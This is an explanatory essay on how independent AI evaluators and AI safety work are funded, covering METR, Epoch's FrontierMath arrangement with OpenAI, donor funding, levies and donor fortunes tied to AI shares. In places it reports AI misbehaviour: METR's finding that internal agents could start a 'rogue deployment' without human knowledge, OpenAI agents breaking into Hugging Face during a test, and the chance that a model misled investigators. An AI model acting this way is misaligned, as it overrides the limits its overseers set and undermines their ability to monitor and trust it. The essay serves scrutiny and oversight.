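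Giving outside evaluators access to models also takes up a company's staff time. A commenter on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* recalled that Anthropic was rebuilding its systems when METR needed to use its models, and that keeping a model running securely for outsiders was a lot of trouble. Someone in the same discussion proposed that if ten people at a lab can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to as well.

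Access has improved much since then. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. The companies are unlikely to have welcomed that finding, so an evaluator that relies on donors and voluntary access can report bad news. But any of the four companies could refuse to take part next time.

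### What evaluators accept from companies

METR takes no money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by frontier lab employees or at their direction. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, had earlier written that it was open to donations from lab employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding. She gave this as an example of METR's conflicting incentives.

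METR now has enough funding to be strict. METR's *Updates* reports funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR's named supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, but not Coefficient Giving. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

METR accepts free model access and free tokens, the units of text that labs charge for, from AI labs. It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR can't pay salaries with these gifts, but they lower its costs, and a lab can stop giving them at any time.

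Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, lists in *Funders* its paid and unpaid work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as investment firms such as Bridgewater. Epoch prefers projects it can publish, and asks whether it will have full editorial control over what it publishes. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that donors don't subsidise its clients.

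Epoch publishes amounts for nearly all its large donations but not for its fees, so outsiders can't calculate how much it depends on AI companies. Coefficient has given about $47.8 million, or 96%, of the $50.1 million in donations with published amounts. Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It argues that gains would help it do more in a future where its work matters most, but the shares give it a financial interest in an industry it measures.

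| Evaluator | What it takes from AI companies | Who else pays | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Model access and free credits, but no money | Many donors, and some government money | A ban on company money and on lab employees' donations |
| Redwood Research | Access and free credits for its 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents, with no payment | Mainly Coefficient Giving | Donor funding |
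| Apollo Research | Fees for evaluations | Investors and some donors | Board seats reserved for "mission directors" |
| Epoch AI | Fees for benchmarks, evaluations and advice | Mainly Coefficient Giving | Editorial control and disclosure of sponsors |

METR's rule is the easiest for outsiders to understand. Apollo's depends on what its mission directors do in meetings nobody else attends, and Epoch's depends on prompt disclosure, which did not happen in its best-known project.

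### How OpenAI paid for FrontierMath

Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. It kept the problems secret to stop AI models from learning the answers in training. At the time, the best models solved about 2% of them. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2%, and it used the score in its marketing.

OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see them and their solutions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal this. It asked before the November announcement but didn't get permission until just before OpenAI presented o3. A new version of Epoch's paper, dated 20 December, thanked OpenAI for its support.

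The agreement left Epoch free to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them never heard. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most of the more than 60 contributors believed only Epoch would use their work. One of Epoch's contractors complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, then apologised (Fortune, January 2025).

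Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and Besiroglu said the company had agreed verbally not to. But a developer can gain from seeing a test without training on it, for example by learning which areas of mathematics its model needs more training in. Readers who thought o3's score was independent had no reason to consider this, because they didn't know who owned the questions.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start, and to publish such agreements. It also began withholding from OpenAI the solutions to 50 of the 300 problems. Effective Altruism Forum user bruce pointed out that this set was unfinished when Besiroglu first mentioned it as a safeguard.

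Comparing a model's scores on the 50 protected problems and the other 250 can reveal only a large advantage from access to the solutions. If the model's true success rate were 25% on both sets, chance alone could produce a gap of 13 percentage points. A five-point gain from that access would probably go unnoticed.

Epoch could test any company's models on FrontierMath and publish the results, so OpenAI had not bought control over the scores. Epoch had approached several other potential funders before the deal. A donor willing to pay could therefore have prevented the problem, although Epoch says OpenAI also contributed technical expertise. Schmidt Sciences has since supported the pilot of a successor, FrontierMath: Open Problems, for which OpenAI later commissioned a tool that checks solutions.

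### Who paid to investigate OpenAI's agents?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI invited two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail.

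OpenAI paid them nothing, and donors covered their salaries. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* gives the exact sum as $36,566,000. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, had already given Redwood four early grants totalling $9.4 million, and later one of $10.7 million over 18 months. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that organisations like Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy.

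OpenAI gave the investigators free credits for its own models, and they used about $400,000 of them in six days. At that rate, 250 working days would cost about $17 million, nearly a quarter of METR's recent commitments. METR could have paid for this one investigation itself, but it would have to cut other work if it paid list prices for all its computing.

The outside evaluators also needed access that money couldn't have bought. OpenAI raised the rate limit on their use of its models tenfold, gave them about 1,300 records of agents' work, and let them question nine of its researchers. When they found gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, which extended a planned two-day visit to six days.

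But OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates covered, and the agreed scope left out how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigators couldn't search the company's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had restricted. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

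This was much less than METR wanted. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal to let outside experts run the models and analyse their training data. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

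Wijk and colleagues admit that the need for access influenced some of their judgements during drafting and redaction, because they knew a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They stand by their conclusions. Their admission is useful evidence that evaluators can feel the same pressure as a paid auditor even when they have no fee at stake.

The investigators had far too much material to read, so they used the free credits to analyse it with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They could have bought access to another company's model, but OpenAI would probably not have let a competitor's model process its confidential records.

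Donor funding made this investigation more independent than one paid for by the company. Coefficient has no contract with OpenAI that a critical report could endanger, though donors whose wealth is in AI shares would have a conflict of interest. But donors can't make a company open its records.

### Evidence from pollution audits and drug studies

Auditors in other industries have faced the same conflict for much longer, and economists have tested a remedy. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande et al., 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India. Industrial plants there had to have a private auditor measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

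The economists randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements to check them, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, when 59% actually did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants responded by cutting pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, a modest improvement but a more important one than accurate reporting.

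This is strong evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid can corrupt their reports. It doesn't isolate the effect of central payment, because the economists changed several things at once. The repeat measurements may explain much of the result, since an auditor who expects to be checked has good reason to be honest whoever pays.

Repeating the test should work well as a check on some AI evaluations. If an evaluator reports that a model can find a certain kind of software flaw, another team with the same access can rerun the test. A judgement about whether a model would deceive its developers in a situation nobody has tried is harder to check, because there is no agreed limit to compare it with and two honest experts could disagree.

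Random assignment would be more difficult. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a pool of auditors who did similar work. AI has only a handful of frontier labs, and few evaluators have the skills and security to examine their unreleased models. Choosing at random among three suitable evaluators would still stop a lab from picking the friendliest, but each would expect to evaluate the same lab again soon. Gujarat's auditors also worked under a regulator that could punish a plant, while AI evaluators have mostly relied on labs inviting them.

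The evidence from medicine is about sponsored research, not audits. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who had paid for them. Studies sponsored by manufacturers were 27% more likely to report favourable results on effectiveness and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of all independent studies had favourable results, about 64% of sponsored ones would.

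The usual measures of quality did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies were even somewhat more likely to have adequate blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. The gap may arise because sponsors test their products against weak rival treatments or leave bad results unpublished. Some of it could also arise without bias, if companies mostly pay to test products that already look promising. Because the review compared existing studies and couldn't assign sponsors at random, it gives weaker evidence of cause than the Gujarat experiment.

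Its figures shouldn't be applied to AI evaluations, but its lesson about quality also applies to them. An evaluator can do careful, honest work on questions that a company has chosen because the answers will be tolerable. OpenAI's limits on the Hugging Face investigation created this risk. METR had reduced it on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, by publishing the questions it thought such an investigation should answer. Readers could therefore see what was missing, much as a public register of drug trials lets them notice when a trial's results were never published.

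### Fees, donations, levies and taxes

| Source of money | Who usually chooses the evaluator | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company fees | The company | Money grows with demand for tests | A harsh report can cost the next contract |
| Philanthropy | Donors and the evaluator itself | No fee to lose | Few large donors, and no right of access |
| A levy on AI companies | A regulator or independent body | Companies pay but can't withhold the money | Needs a law, and companies may lobby over how the body spends it |
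| General taxation | A government | Can come with legal powers | Political priorities change, and skilled staff are hard to keep |

Fees paid by AI companies are least worrying for routine tests that someone else can repeat, and most worrying after an incident, when the company has the most to lose and holds the evidence on its own computers.

A levy is the closest match to Gujarat's central pool. The US Congress created a similar levy in 2002 when it made listed companies pay for a board that inspects their auditors. The cost to AI companies would be small. A levy of 0.15% on Anthropic's $47 billion of annual revenue would raise about $70 million, roughly what METR raised from all its donors in six months. But a levy would work poorly if companies still decided which evaluators to let in.

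Government funding already exceeds METR's budget. 凤凰网's *英国拨款1亿英镑建AI生物安全实验室 OpenAI、Anthropic提供最高2亿英镑模型额度* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage, says the UK will give its AI Security Institute a further £120 million, about $160 million. It calls the institute the world's best-funded government body that regularly evaluates frontier models. But Berger told Smith that government institutes have struggled to keep their staff.

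Governments also accept gifts from the companies. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that the two companies will supplement the British government's £100 million with up to £200 million in credits and model access instead of cash. These presumably cost the companies less than their stated value. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, so it won't mainly be judging its sponsors. An official evaluator that relied on similar gifts would have a greater conflict of interest.

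The UK's Alignment Project pools money from OpenAI and other companies with public and charitable funds, which shows how a government can put some distance between companies and the researchers they fund. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, its backers also include the AI safety institutes of Canada and Australia, UK research agencies and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, nearly half of the £12 million added by the second group of funders.

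More than 800 applicants from 42 countries sought funding. The institute shortlisted 101 and chose 60 after expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The programme funds research on how to align AI, but it doesn't give recipients the right to inspect a company's models. Companies may find it easier to fund research on open questions in mathematics and economics than an examination of their own conduct.

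According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. If each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, Illinois will start with the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. METR's current rules would also prevent it from taking such a fee, so the work would go to evaluators with looser rules. METR already accepts payment from the European AI Office, so it could probably accept payment from a public pool in Illinois.

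## What happens when donors' fortunes depend on AI companies?

AI safety has already lost a major funder to the collapse of one company. Sam Bankman-Fried launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. It awarded roughly $32 million to AI safety that year, more than a quarter of the total given by it and the three main surviving funds. By mid-November the fund had no staff and FTX was bankrupt.

### How FTX's money disappeared

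The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its promised grants. Some recipients had already left jobs or hired people because of those promises.

Recipients could also lose money they had already received. US bankruptcy law lets the administrators of a failed company reclaim some of the payments it made before collapsing, including gifts. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist organisations, agreed to return about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group, chose to return a $1.25 million grant because it thought the money belonged to FTX's customers and creditors.

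The collapse of FTX also hurt people who had never applied to it for funding. With more organisations competing for less money, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in the affected areas while it worked out how much to raise its standards. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried, the best-known effective altruist, of fraud in 2023. Dina (2026) writes in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* that the scandal nearly discredited the movement.

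FTX's most valuable asset turned out to be its stake in Anthropic. Bankman-Fried had bought about 8% of the company for $500 million, and the administrators sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors. Later funding rounds would have diluted it, but even 2% of Anthropic was worth $30 billion at its stock market listing price in November 2026.

FTX is an imperfect guide to what could go wrong with AI wealth. It had spent its customers' deposits, which is why the administrators had a claim on its gifts. Anthropic and OpenAI have real products and revenue. If donors sell their shares in these companies and give away the cash, a later crash in AI shares would shrink future grants, but recipients could normally keep what they had already received. The FTX problem most likely to recur is people making plans that depend on money they haven't yet received.

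### The new fortunes

Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) values that commitment at $112 billion at the listing price. The shares' first-day rise added about $19 billion.

Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, according to Digital Journal's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). Unlike a charitable foundation, it won't have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year or publish its tax returns.

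Anthropic's 5,300 employees may become large donors too. When they donate shares, the company matches the gift with its own shares. It also works with providers of donor-advised funds. The matching uses no cash, but it has a cost for other shareholders. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic showed prospective investors included a non-cash expense for the matching.

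Most of this money isn't available yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 because of a lock-up, a period after a stock market listing when insiders must keep their shares.

The OpenAI Foundation holds the largest single pool of donor wealth tied to an AI company. Its 26% stake in OpenAI is worth about $220 billion at a company valuation of $850 billion. The foundation planned to give away at least $1 billion in 2026, and that minimum is less than 0.5% of the stake's value.

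Ransohoff (2026) added up these fortunes in *The third wave of American philanthropy* in May, before the listing. Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, described the calculations as napkin maths.

| Source | Ransohoff's estimate, May 2026 | At Anthropic's listing price | Does a charity already own it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | $220 billion | Yes |
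| Anthropic's founders | $90 billion | $112 billion | No, apart from shares they have already given |
| Anthropic's employees | $60 billion | roughly $90 billion | Only the part in donor-advised funds |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | not counted | $75 billion | No, Anthropic owns the fund |
| **Total** | **$370 billion** | **roughly $500 billion** | |

The employees' $90 billion is the least reliable number in the table. It is based on Ransohoff's guess of $60 billion and the assumption that the employees' charitable shares gained as much as Anthropic's other shares between May and November. Ransohoff scaled up her figure from someone else's estimate of $20 billion to $40 billion, made when Anthropic was worth $350 billion. Scaling that range in proportion to Anthropic's value would have given $51 billion to $103 billion, so she chose a figure near the bottom.

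### Which commitments are binding?

The founders' pledge is a public statement of intent and is not legally binding. They may well keep it, since breaking such a prominent promise would be embarrassing and several of them have long cared about charity. But a founder could wait 20 years to give without breaking the pledge, so a safety charity can't borrow against it.

Donors can't take back shares they have put in a donor-advised fund, but the law sets no deadline for the money to reach a working charity.

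In *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 conversation in Asterisk, which Coefficient Giving funds, Coefficient's Alexander Berger and the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich disagreed most about donor-advised funds. Reich called them a scandal. Donors get their full tax benefit at once, and the funds' sponsors earn fees on whatever stays invested, so they have a reason to keep it there. Berger was less worried, because these funds pay out around 20% of their assets a year on average, while private foundations typically pay out 5%.

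Reich replied that the industry publishes averages, not accounts for each fund. This is a good objection, because if half the money sat in funds that paid out 40% a year and the other half in funds that paid out nothing, the average would still be 20%. Newly rich engineers with demanding jobs seem more likely than most donors to put off deciding where to give the money.

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity and already owns its shares, so the open question is how quickly it will spend. Berger noted that it is technically a public charity, which has no minimum payout, but he expects it to become a private foundation. It would then have to distribute 5% of its $220 billion each year, or about $11 billion. Reich pointed out that it could legally meet its promise to give away $1 billion by moving the money into a donor-advised fund, though Berger doubted that it would.

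Anthropic's own fund is probably the hardest to hold to any commitment. The company can decide what the fund pays for and how fast it spends, and with no public tax return, outsiders will have to rely on what Anthropic tells them. But an ordinary company can spend money to lobby and to support political candidates, which is an advantage for some kinds of safety work. US charities can't support candidates, and private foundations face tight limits on lobbying.

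### If AI shares crash

Ransohoff assumed that donors would want to spend 10% of their assets a year. The general formula, with a term added for a fall in share prices, is:

*annual giving = assets × (1 − fall in value) × share given away each year*

Starting from $370 billion, this calculation gives $37 billion a year if the shares hold their value and $7.4 billion if they lose 80% of it. Ransohoff acknowledged that the companies could stumble as FTX had, and also calculated a hopeful case of around $100 billion, in which valuations double and donors spend 15%.

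| Share given away each year | At $370 billion | After an 80% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $5.6 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 5%, typical of private foundations | $18.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
| 10%, Ransohoff's assumption | $37 billion | $7.4 billion |
| 20%, the average for donor-advised funds | $74 billion | $14.8 billion |

The top row uses the rate at which, according to Reich, rich Americans have tended to give in earlier waves of wealth. That rate applies to everything they own, not just money set aside for charity, so the comparison is pessimistic. But a drop in the rate from 10% to 1.5% would cut giving by more than an 80% crash in the share price would, so charities that watch only the share price could miss a large fall in donations.

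Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked a handful of people in the field how likely frontier labs are to lose roughly 80% of their valuation or revenue within two years. One of them, who had asked Claude and got an answer of 10%, would have guessed higher. These are hunches, but if the chance is 10%, expected giving falls only from $37 billion to about $34 billion. This small drop is a little misleading, because charities would receive far less than the average if a crash happened.

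Only a fraction of the new money will go to AI safety, and nobody knows how large a fraction. The philosopher Peter Singer hopes much of it will go to extreme poverty, and at least one Anthropic founder plans to give to a US government savings programme for children. If AI safety got 5% of Ransohoff's $37 billion, it would receive $1.85 billion a year. The thirteen funders in Manifund's table expect to give the same amount in 2026, so the field's income would roughly double to $3.7 billion.

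If AI shares then fell by 80%, the new donors' contribution would drop to $370 million. Total funding would fall by 40% if the older donors kept giving the same amount, and by 65% if they had to halve their giving. Safety organisations that had grown to spend the full $3.7 billion would have to lay off much of their staff, and many of those people would be looking for work in AI just as AI companies were also laying people off.

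The older donors would probably be affected. Chen suspects that much of Jaan Tallinn's and Dustin Moskovitz's wealth depends on AI. Most of Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, is investing heavily in AI. Donors were affected on a smaller scale in 2022, when technology shares fell and Open Philanthropy cut its planned giving to GiveWell's recommended health charities that year from $500 million to $350 million.

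### Would the field need the money less after a crash?

According to The Next Web, a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies just when the case for that scrutiny grew stronger. One of Chen's commenters suggested instead that funding might matter much less after an AI crash, because dangerous systems would be further away.

Both could be right, depending on why the shares fell. If investors sold because AI progress had stalled, the field would have more time and could manage with less money. If they sold because cheaper rivals had taken the labs' customers, the technology would be as dangerous as before and more companies would have it. A serious accident could also cause a crash, and then demand for outside investigators would rise while their funding fell. Chen gives the example of a government shutting down Anthropic and favouring a competitor, which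 would not slow AI down.

Stalled AI progress seems the most likely cause of a fall as large as 80%, so some of the lost money would have been less urgently needed. But progress could resume after three years, and by then it might be impossible to reassemble a team of specialists that had broken up.

The Next Web is also premature in describing scrutiny of the labs as already becoming dependent on their valuations. The grant behind its main example, Redwood Research, came from a fortune made mostly at Facebook. In Manifund's table for 2026, only the OpenAI Foundation's row, about 13% of the total, consists entirely of money from a frontier lab's shares. Scrutiny will come to depend on the labs' valuations if the new money arrives and the field grows to match it.

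Funders have responded to the expected increase in donations by spending more now. In the Asterisk conversation, Berger advised donors with cash to give faster, both to fill today's gaps and to build organisations that later donors can support. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, explains that Good Ventures is accelerating its giving to global health on a very large scale, partly because it expects large increases from other funders.

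A charity that grows on early money gains several years if a wave of new donors follows. But this strategy also adds risk, because if AI shares crash first, the older donors will have less left and the newer ones won't be there to take over.

Shares that can't be sold are a problem for donors who expect extremely powerful AI within a few years, even without a crash. Tallinn has called illiquidity a big constraint on his philanthropy and said that his policy of investing in start-ups and giving away the proceeds doesn't work well if time is very short. Anthropic's listing should help, but a donor worried about 2027 would have preferred to have the cash in 2025.

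### What Moskovitz and Tallinn own

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake, now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from selling it. This comes from a New York Times report on the day of the listing, which *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces in part. The couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. It could be Good Ventures, but nothing public confirms that.

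Tallinn's early purchases of Anthropic shares are well documented, unlike the size of whatever he holds today.

Moskovitz and Tallinn have both criticised the industry they invested in. Moskovitz, once a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board, told the New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and every other frontier company should slow down. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round and, two years later, signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They are the best counterexamples to the idea that AI shareholders can't support a slowdown, although both were already rich and had long been worried about AI when they invested.

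### Can shareholders fund a lab's critics?

Suppose a campaign for strict limits on AI asks a donor for $1 million. The grant would make a law that halves the value of AI companies more likely by a tenth of a percentage point. The financial cost to a donor who holds AI shares is then:

*expected loss = added chance of the law × fall in share price × value of shares held*

An engineer with $10 million of Anthropic shares in a donor-advised fund would expect to lose $5,000 of future giving, a tiny fraction of the grant itself. The OpenAI Foundation, with $220 billion in OpenAI shares, would expect to lose $110 million, 110 times the size of the grant. The Foundation could still decide that a safer world was worth the loss, since that is its mission, but its directors would have to approve a grant that looked very costly for all their other programmes.

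On this simple model, money spread among thousands of employees creates a much weaker conflict of interest than the same money held by one institution. Berger made a related point when Smith asked him about the impression that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation". Berger rejected the label and said Coefficient had basically no idea how much it would receive, because Anthropic's donors are "just [a] bunch of individuals". In July he had guessed that well under half of the new money would follow the advice of organisations like his.

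However, the model leaves out most of what makes people loyal. Employees also hold shares they mean to keep, and they work with the people a campaign would criticise. Most of them presumably joined Anthropic because they thought a careful lab at the frontier makes the world safer, and a donor who believes that would refuse to fund a campaign to shut such labs even without a financial motive.

The greatest fear of some effective altruists is that donors whose fortunes depend on AI companies will mainly fund technical research, which assumes that alignment is solvable and that work on the most advanced models helps to solve it. Groups that reject those assumptions, or want to fight the industry through politics, would get little money and could look marginal next to a research field many times their size. Some of these critics also expect funded researchers to become a source of reassurance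 for the labs.

That last step needs evidence. METR has used donors' money and the labs' voluntary cooperation to publish findings that the labs must have disliked. But the narrower worry about what gets funded seems right. Selling the shares wouldn't resolve it, and donors with different views would be needed, because a former Anthropic engineer with a diversified portfolio would have much the same beliefs.

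Feuds between companies could also distort which groups get funded. Anthropic's shareholders might give generously to a group that investigates OpenAI, while people who made their money at OpenAI might be more willing to fund Anthropic's critics. Even if these groups did honest work, they could look as if they were being paid to attack a rival.

### The OpenAI Foundation as a funder

The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's largest charitable shareholder, has the most obvious conflict of interest of any large safety funder. Its "AI resilience" programme includes support for independent testing and evaluation of AI models, according to OpenAI. The programme's head, Wojciech Zaremba, co-founded OpenAI and still worked there when he was chosen. If the Foundation paid an evaluator to test OpenAI's models, it would be doing so on the advice of one of the company's founders.

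The attorneys general who let OpenAI restructure in 2025 acknowledged concerns about conflicts of interest and the board's independence, the Chronicle of Philanthropy reports. OpenAI defends the arrangement by saying that the Foundation's charitable resources grow with the company's commercial success. This is true, but that financial link is also what creates the conflict of interest.

However, Fortune (2026) reports that the Foundation has hired Jacob Trefethen, who ran science and health grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, to lead similar work. People with experience at an independent funder may be quicker to notice an improper request. But life sciences is the area where OpenAI's interests matter least, so his hiring is weak evidence of how the Foundation will treat a watchdog.

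A fair test would be whether the Foundation has funded a group that had recently embarrassed OpenAI. Outsiders can't tell until it publishes its list of AI resilience grants.

### The case for taking the money

Defenders of the new donors can argue that if safety groups refused all money from AI shares, the shareholders would give to something else and the labs would face less scrutiny. Berger told Smith that building guardrails is a natural role for philanthropy because governments won't move as fast, and that AI companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves.

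Early employees of an AI company are among the few rich people who understand the technology. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted by AsiaOne, thinks their sense of "extreme peril" should lead them to give more urgently than earlier tycoons did. He adds, however, that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their money.

Reich has a deeper objection, which applies even to donors with no conflict of interest. He describes large-scale philanthropy as the use of private assets for public influence, subsidised by other taxpayers, and thinks people should scrutinise it before they feel grateful for it. Berger sees it as ordinary charity on a larger scale, and values it most when it helps people whom voters and markets neglect, such as those who would benefit from a malaria vaccine. That defence works well for malaria but is harder to apply to AI policy, where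 the donors have strong views about how to govern the industry that made them rich, and where voters are among the people affected.

Reich nevertheless recommends organisations like Coefficient to new donors. He has found that rich people in Silicon Valley want their giving to be effective, to be finished within their lifetimes, and to need very few staff, but that they can usually manage only two of these by themselves. Giving the money to an experienced grantmaker lets them achieve all three. Giving it to Coefficient would also mean that a funder that already provides over half of the field's money would make more of the field's decisions.

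### Ways to limit the damage

The clearest safeguard is Coefficient Giving's rule that any equity it receives from AI and biosecurity companies goes to a malaria charity. Coefficient Giving will pass the shares on immediately, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

The rule helps with both problems. Coefficient can support a law without losing money, even if the law would hurt a company it has invested in, and a crash in that company's shares doesn't shrink its budget for AI safety. The malaria charity takes on the risk instead, and warns its donors that the gift will produce no cash for some time. But AI safety also gives up any gains from the investment. Tallinn's Metaplanet takes the opposite approach, so its giving to AI safety rises and falls with how well its start-ups do.

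Coefficient's rule has two gaps. It applies "by default", which allows exceptions, and it covers companies that Coefficient invests in, so it doesn't settle what happens to the Anthropic shares that Moskovitz and Tuna bought in 2021. They transferred those shares to the unnamed nonprofit, so they don't get richer from them if Anthropic does well. But the nonprofit still gains when the share price rises, and if it funds work on AI policy, it has the same conflict of interest.

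The Astralis Foundation, which takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, has been able to fund politically sensitive work whose conclusions American labs might not always welcome. Its call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can gain leverage over AI and use that leverage to make AI safer.

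Astralis ran the call with Macroscopic Ventures, an early investor in Anthropic. Nothing suggests that this influenced the call, but it shows how hard it is to decide which donors are too closely tied to AI companies. A ban on gifts from companies and their staff doesn't cover early investors, who may own far more shares than a typical employee.

| Safeguard | Effect on conflicts of interest | Effect of a crash in AI shares |
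|---|---|---|
| Coefficient gives equity to a malaria charity | Removes its stake in the companies it invests in | AI safety grants don't depend on those shares |
| Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit | Ends personal profit, but not the nonprofit's | The nonprofit loses unless it has sold |
| Astralis refuses company and staff money | Strong, but doesn't cover early investors | Limited, unless its other donors own AI shares |
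| Donors sell their AI shares early | Removes the financial motive, but not the loyalty | Mostly protects their future giving |
| Donors pay several years of a grant in advance | Protects the recipient until the money runs out | Recipient can normally keep the cash |

Selling early may be the most useful thing a new donor can do. A donor with $100 million in AI shares would have $20 million left after an 80% fall. If the donor had first moved half into other investments, and those fell by 20% in the same crash, $50 million would be left. The donor would miss out on gains if AI shares kept rising, and a committed employee may feel that selling shows a lack of faith. A donor-advised fund pays no capital gains tax when it sells shares, which removes one common reason to wait.

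Recipients can protect themselves too, by keeping larger reserves and hiring only as fast as money arrives. How strict they need to be about the source of that money depends on their work. A team that studies how neural networks represent concepts risks little by accepting a donation from an Anthropic engineer, since other researchers can check its results. An organisation that investigates Anthropic risks much more. METR's ban on donations from frontier lab employees therefore makes sense for METR, but it will cost the organisation more money every year if those employees become the field's main donors.

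## How did the funding mix change the field's size and research?

The number of people working full-time on reducing catastrophic risks from AI rose from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. Charities employed roughly half of those counted in 2025. That count includes few of the AI companies' own safety staff, and counting them more fully would double the companies' share.

### Counting people and organisations

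In January 2023, 80,000 Hours published an estimate of 400 people in the field, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. It thought that about three quarters of them did technical research, and guessed that another 800 people worked in supporting roles.

For 2025, *Safety Research & Resources* gives about 600 people in technical research and 500 in governance and policy. These figures come from lists of 70 technical organisations, two or three of which had closed, and 45 others. The compiler found the organisations partly with an AI search tool and estimated staff numbers from their websites. Sorting the active organisations by type gives this rough split:

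| Employer | Technical research | Policy, forecasting and advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| Charities and independent groups | 275 | 315 |
| Universities | 135 | 55 |
| AI labs and other companies | 165 | 20 |
| Governments | 50 | 100 |

Apollo Research and Luthien count as charities here because they had not yet become companies. The lists contain many errors. Apart Research, a charity, appears twice. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley is listed with 10 people, but a researcher there counted about 18. Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre is listed with 25, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on the relevant risks.

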